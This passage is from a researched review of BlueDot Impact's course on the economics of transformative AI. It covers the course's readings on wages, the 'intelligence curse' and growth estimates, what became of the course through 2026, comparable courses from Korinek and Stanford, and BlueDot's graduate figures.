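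The fall in the labour share is much better supported than any particular fall in wages. Trammell and Korinek show that models which fit today's data equally well can imply very different wages after full automation. People may also keep some work because customers want a person to do it, for example in childcare, sport or religion.

### Why governments might stop investing in people

Luke Drago, who led the curriculum's design, co-wrote another of the unit's required texts, *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025). Its argument begins inside companies, where AI agents first do the work of junior staff, so firms hire fewer graduates. As the agents improve, firms cut the layers of staff above, and those that don't lose out to competitors. People with money can then buy first-rate work without finding and persuading talented people, while people without money lose their main way to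 improve their position.

Governments and companies invest in people partly because it pays. Schools, for example, produce skilled workers, who generate profits and taxes. States that get their money from oil often neglect their citizens because they don't depend on them for revenue, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that if AI does the work, every powerful organisation will have the incentives of an oil state. Power would become severely concentrated, and whoever owned capital at the time of the change would keep their advantage permanently.

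Their use of the economics is somewhat one-sided. They cite Korinek and Suh as showing that wages plummet "by default", but the fall depends on the scenario, and their own caption mentions one in which wages recover. Still, their argument doesn't really require wages to fall. If nearly all income goes to capital, a government's revenue no longer depends on its workers, even if they are well paid.

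The best objection is that citizens also have votes. Norway has a lot of oil and looks after its people well, and a majority that had lost its jobs would have good reason to tax the owners of AI. Drago and Laine accept that powerful organisations also care about people who can remove them, and their best-case scenario is a richer, more unequal Norway. But they doubt that votes would be enough. Rulers with automated armies would need the cooperation of fewer people, and large reductions in inequality have historically come from war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and rarely from political choice.

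That reply makes the danger plausible, but not the default outcome. Oil states vary a lot, and Norway was already a democracy when it found oil. If institutions matter that much, voters' best chance is to set the rules for taxing and owning AI while employers and governments still need them. Drago and Laine propose protecting society against AI catastrophes so that there is less reason to centralise control, building AI that serves individual users, and strengthening democratic institutions.

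Later research describes two other routes to concentrated power, neither of which depends on governments losing interest in their citizens. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises papers from a September 2025 conference. One finds that a country importing AI from a monopolist can lose jobs and purchasing power at once. Another argues that AI could make central planning more efficient than markets, which would make control of the AI the main political question.

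### The missing low estimate

The required texts contain much scepticism about explosive growth. Besides the objections above, Trammell and Korinek discuss the possibility that adding researchers may not speed up research much, and that firms may invest less in inventions if rivals soon overtake them. They also note that the economic data so far show no sign of a take-off. The optional list includes William Nordhaus's paper on whether an economic singularity is approaching.

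Nearly all of this is about how far very capable AI would raise growth. The stored lists for Units 4 and 5 omit the best-known argument that the gains will be small, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI is likely to affect by the average cost saving, and estimates that total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) will rise by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Trammell and Korinek list the paper among studies that focus on production and leave out AI's effect on research. Its estimate of what AI can do also looks dated after the progress of 2026. Even so, participants would have learned a lot from working out which of its numbers would have to change, and by how much, to raise 0.07% to 3%.

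The readings also come from a fairly small circle of writers. Erdil and Besiroglu thank Korinek for feedback, Inference Magazine thanks Trammell, and *The Intelligence Curse* cites Korinek and Suh as well as the Inference article. Teachers often assign their own work, but the Unit 5 lists include no published reply to Drago's.

These two units give little space to policy. Apart from Drago and Laine's proposals, the required readings are mostly about forecasting what AI will do, and none has a title about taxation, competition law or support for displaced workers. The 2025 conference had a group of papers on policy, including one on redesigning public finance for when wage taxes raise much less. An economist in a finance ministry would probably have found that paper more useful than another growth model.

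## What became of the course, April 2025 to December 2026

From 25 to 27 April 2025, soon after the first round began, Apart Research and BlueDot Impact held a research sprint that built on the course. It offered more on policy, which some economists had wanted. In the invitation, BlueDot asked how to ensure broad prosperity and which governance structures and incentives might guide AI development, along with more familiar questions about labour markets and productivity. People could take part online or in person at CEEALAR, a residential centre in Blackpool for people in the effective altruism movement.

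The sprint began with open research questions, followed by a weekend of joint research. Afterwards, participants with exceptional projects could get further support through Apart Research's fellowship. Apart uses weekends like this to find talent. Entry is easy, and Apart selects people for its longer research programmes by the quality of their work. The format probably suits programmers, who can build a working tool in a weekend, better than economists. Three days is enough to sketch a model but rarely enough to test it against data.

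The first cohort was probably near the end of its own projects by the time of the sprint. The study of job displacement in Brazil by Ajimoti and colleagues may well have come out of the sprint, since BlueDot and Apart were involved in both. It's unclear who won, or whether any entry led to a fellowship. A year later the two organisations worked together again, on biology. In *AIxBio Hackathon*, Apart's operations lead, Kamil, invited people to spend 24 to 26 April 2026 building tools to screen DNA synthesis and give early warning of pandemics.

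### A new website and a new plan

BlueDot also moved all its courses onto one website. It had run separate sites for AI safety and biosecurity, which it said split its technical resources even though many students took courses in both fields. Past participants kept their materials and certificates. BlueDot had already launched The Future of AI, a short introduction, on the new site. Its exercises and interactive demonstrations were on the page, so people could complete it alone. The economics course ended up in a similar form.

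BlueDot's plan for a new set of courses was a bigger change. BlueDot Impact (2025) traced the plan to December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason before answering, whose test results surprised even experts. BlueDot decided that its courses didn't cover enough and interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety, who disagreed about strategy. Some worried mostly about bad actors and wanted governments to control AI centrally, while others worried mostly about concentrated power and wanted decentralised development and a more resilient society.

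BlueDot settled on "defence in depth", which means stacking independent safeguards, as nuclear reactors and airlines do, so that one can fail without causing a disaster. If each of three independent safeguards stops 90% of threats, only one threat in 1,000 gets past all three. If the safeguards share a weakness, many more get through. BlueDot's version has five layers:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples | People BlueDot wanted to train |
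|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop unsafe actors from building dangerous AI | Treaties, rules on computing power | Treaty negotiators, chip security experts, policy designers |
| Detect | Find out what AI can do before it causes harm | Capability tests, research into models' inner workings | Interpretability researchers, evaluators, compliance auditors |
| Constrain | Keep dangerous AI under control | Alignment and control techniques | Control engineers, alignment researchers, red-teamers |
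| Withstand | Make society resilient to AI-enabled threats | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, crisis response | Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists, crisis responders |
| Adapt | Manage the change in society and spread prosperity | Economic policy reform, new forms of governance | Economists, governance researchers, philosophers |

The "adapt" layer fits poorly with the other four, which deal with AI that is dangerous or in the wrong hands. Wages could fall and income could become more concentrated even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Strengthening the other layers would do little about that, which is a good reason to give economists their own course.

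BlueDot's plan had no such course at its first two levels. The starter level was The Future of AI, a two-hour introduction for everyone. The foundational level had four tracks:

- AGI Strategy, for leaders and entrepreneurs
- AI Governance, for policymakers
- Defensive Engineering, for people building protective infrastructure
- Technical AI Safety, for machine learning engineers

Advanced courses on narrower problems would follow, depending on which specialists BlueDot hired and what the field needed most. Economics could have returned as one of these courses. Until then, an economist would have had to join a course for policymakers or strategists.

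BlueDot also left the economics course out of the plan's short opening history of its work, which covers alignment, governance and biosecurity. It praised Luke Drago for co-writing *The Intelligence Curse*, but called him its governance specialist and didn't mention the economics curriculum he had led. BlueDot seems to have regarded the course, then less than a year old, as a side project.

### Online but off the list

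By July 2026, the economics course was missing from BlueDot Impact's list of courses. The list consisted of AGI Strategy, Frontier AI Governance, Technical AI Safety and its follow-up project course, Biosecurity, and The Future of AI. Defensive Engineering had also been left out as the plan changed.

In April 2026, the course's pages still showed all five units and their aims, but no start date or application deadline. On the last unit's *Exercises* page, BlueDot Impact congratulated readers on finishing, encouraged them to share their reflections with their network, and invited them to create a free account to earn a certificate. Its *Next steps* page, about further ways to contribute to AI safety, was still online in June.

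The 2025 certificate required live discussions and a project, so the certificate available to people reading alone in 2026 presumably proves much less.

On 22 November 2026, BlueDot Impact was still accepting rolling applications for the fast-track and advertising the nine-week version. The course description is word for word the same as in its 2025 advert. BlueDot may have forgotten to take the page down.

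A listing from the same month, Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Economics of Transformative AI (Multi week course)*, describes the course as self-paced, with about an hour and a half of material in each unit. According to a notice below the listing, AI generated the text. The time is close to BlueDot's estimates for the required reading, so the AI may have derived the format from the unit pages. The listing also includes an instruction to apply through a form, which is unnecessary for reading a public web page. The listing is therefore weak evidence that BlueDot deliberately turned the course into self-study.

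BlueDot does not appear to have announced a later round or the end of the course. Its blog archive lists 12 posts between April and November 2026, on subjects from biosecurity to staff expenses, and none has a title about economics. BlueDot most likely stopped running groups and left the readings online. The number of rounds it ran before then is unknown.

### What AGI Strategy kept

Most newcomers to BlueDot now start with *AGI Strategy*, which in December 2026 offered 25 hours of study over five days or five weeks. Each day or week, participants read and write for three hours, then join about eight others for a two-hour discussion. BlueDot built the course for experts in fields such as policy and engineering who want to redirect their skills, people heading into AI safety or governance jobs, and ambitious newcomers. It tells applicants that it doesn't care about their CVs. The economics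 course, by contrast, required a background in economics, so participants could discuss growth models without first explaining what they were.

The two courses overlap most on AI progress. In April 2026, the syllabus that included BlueDot Impact's *What future do you want?* gave almost two and a half hours to the intelligence explosion and whether progress would accelerate. The four options in the unit on harm were power concentration, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure.

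Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over the work that makes companies and governments depend on them. *The Intelligence Curse* makes a similar argument. BlueDot allowed an hour and 25 minutes for gradual disempowerment. The next unit covered the "prevent", "constrain" and "withstand" layers of defence but had no section on "adapt", the layer that was supposed to need economists.

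By September, BlueDot had rewritten much of its *AGI Strategy* course. The harms it covered were now loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. BlueDot had also replaced the unit on defensive layers with one on strategy, which had sections on the technical challenge, the pace of AI development and objections to the proposed strategy.

The section on authoritarianism presumably still covered part of the concern about concentrated power. Gradual disempowerment no longer had a section of its own, though it was the topic closest to economics. Neither version had a section on wages, automation or growth. Someone who took AGI Strategy would probably learn why AI companies race each other, but not why automation might raise wages before it lowers them.

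### Two other free courses

Anton Korinek, whose paper with Donghyun Suh is required reading in BlueDot's last unit, teaches economists the theory in an online University of Virginia course on Coursera. He led the work on economics at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. GovAI's *'Economics of AI' Open Online Course* announced the course as free and supported by the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker. GovAI recommended the first module to anyone with a background in social science. The rest is for graduate students and advanced undergraduates in economics. Coursera's *The Economics of AI* puts the level slightly higher, at the first year of a master's or PhD.

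Coursera's *The Economics of AI* lists 96 videos and 43 readings across six modules. Korinek starts with the nature of intelligence and the basics of information theory, then teaches models of technological progress, growth and labour markets. A module on policy covers antitrust, intellectual property and universal basic income, which fills much of the gap in BlueDot's required reading. The last module is about economies in which people aren't the only intelligent agents, and the problem of controlling AI.

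Enrolments on Coursera rose 40%, from 13,180 in September 2025 to 18,410 by May 2026. Enrolling takes a few clicks, so these figures are a poor guide to how many people finished. About 78% of ratings were five stars and 7% were one star. Fewer than one in 200 people enrolled had left a review, and one learner whose praise appears on Coursera was only partway through the first week.

Stanford's summer course, which ran from 16 to 29 August 2025, was much smaller and more intensive. Phil Trammell organised it with Zach Mazlish, an economics doctoral student at Oxford. They planned to teach mainly economic theory that helps to judge whether AI will speed up growth and displace labour. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab counted 48 students, 32 of whom were taking or about to start a PhD in economics. Trammell gave most of the lectures, and guests included Chad Jones, an economist known for models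 in which ideas drive growth.

The lecture course had two 90-minute lectures a day, which came to 30 hours over the ten weekdays alone, three times the live discussion in BlueDot's full course. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Philip Trammell* describes the lecture course as a "2025 course", and it apparently did not run again in 2026.

| | BlueDot, as advertised in 2025 | Korinek | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
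| Audience | Economists in work, research or graduate study | Students with graduate or advanced undergraduate economics | Mainly graduate students in economics |
| Format | Reading and live discussion online | Recorded lectures, readings and six assignments | Lectures in person |
| Time | About 45 hours over nine weeks, or a five-day version | About 30 hours, at any pace | Two weeks |
| Students | No figure published | 18,410 enrolled by May 2026 | 48 in August 2025 |
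| Published feedback | None | 88 reviews | Feedback from the 2025 class |

BlueDot's advantage was its live discussions. Without them, its course is mostly a reading list, and Korinek's lectures give someone studying alone much more guidance. BlueDot's list is better on recent AI because it includes RE-Bench and other work from 2024 and 2025. Korinek's course predates ChatGPT, as a review of it appeared in January 2022.

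### BlueDot's figures on its graduates

BlueDot has published no career results for the economics course. In its 2025 plan, it said that it had trained about 5,000 people across all its courses and that around 1,000 graduates were working in "high-impact jobs" at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

At least 3,500 of the 5,000 had trained by the end of 2024, before the economics course existed, which leaves at most about 1,500 for all of BlueDot's courses in 2025. If 100 of them took the economics course, the overall figure would be one in five whether all 100 had high-impact jobs and 18.4% of BlueDot's other graduates did, or none of the 100 did and 20.4% of the others did. There is therefore no way to tell from the overall figure whether the economics course helped anyone's career.

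It is also poor evidence for BlueDot's courses in general. BlueDot didn't define "high-impact" or compare its graduates with similar people who hadn't taken a course. Some graduates may already have had such jobs, since BlueDot counts government policymakers and technical staff at leading AI companies among the people it has trained.

BlueDot's totals have grown since, though not consistently. It claimed more than 6,000 alumni in April 2026 but only "over 5,000" people trained in July. In December, it gave two figures on the same page, more than 10,000 alumni and 12,000 people trained. BlueDot didn't break down any of these totals by course.
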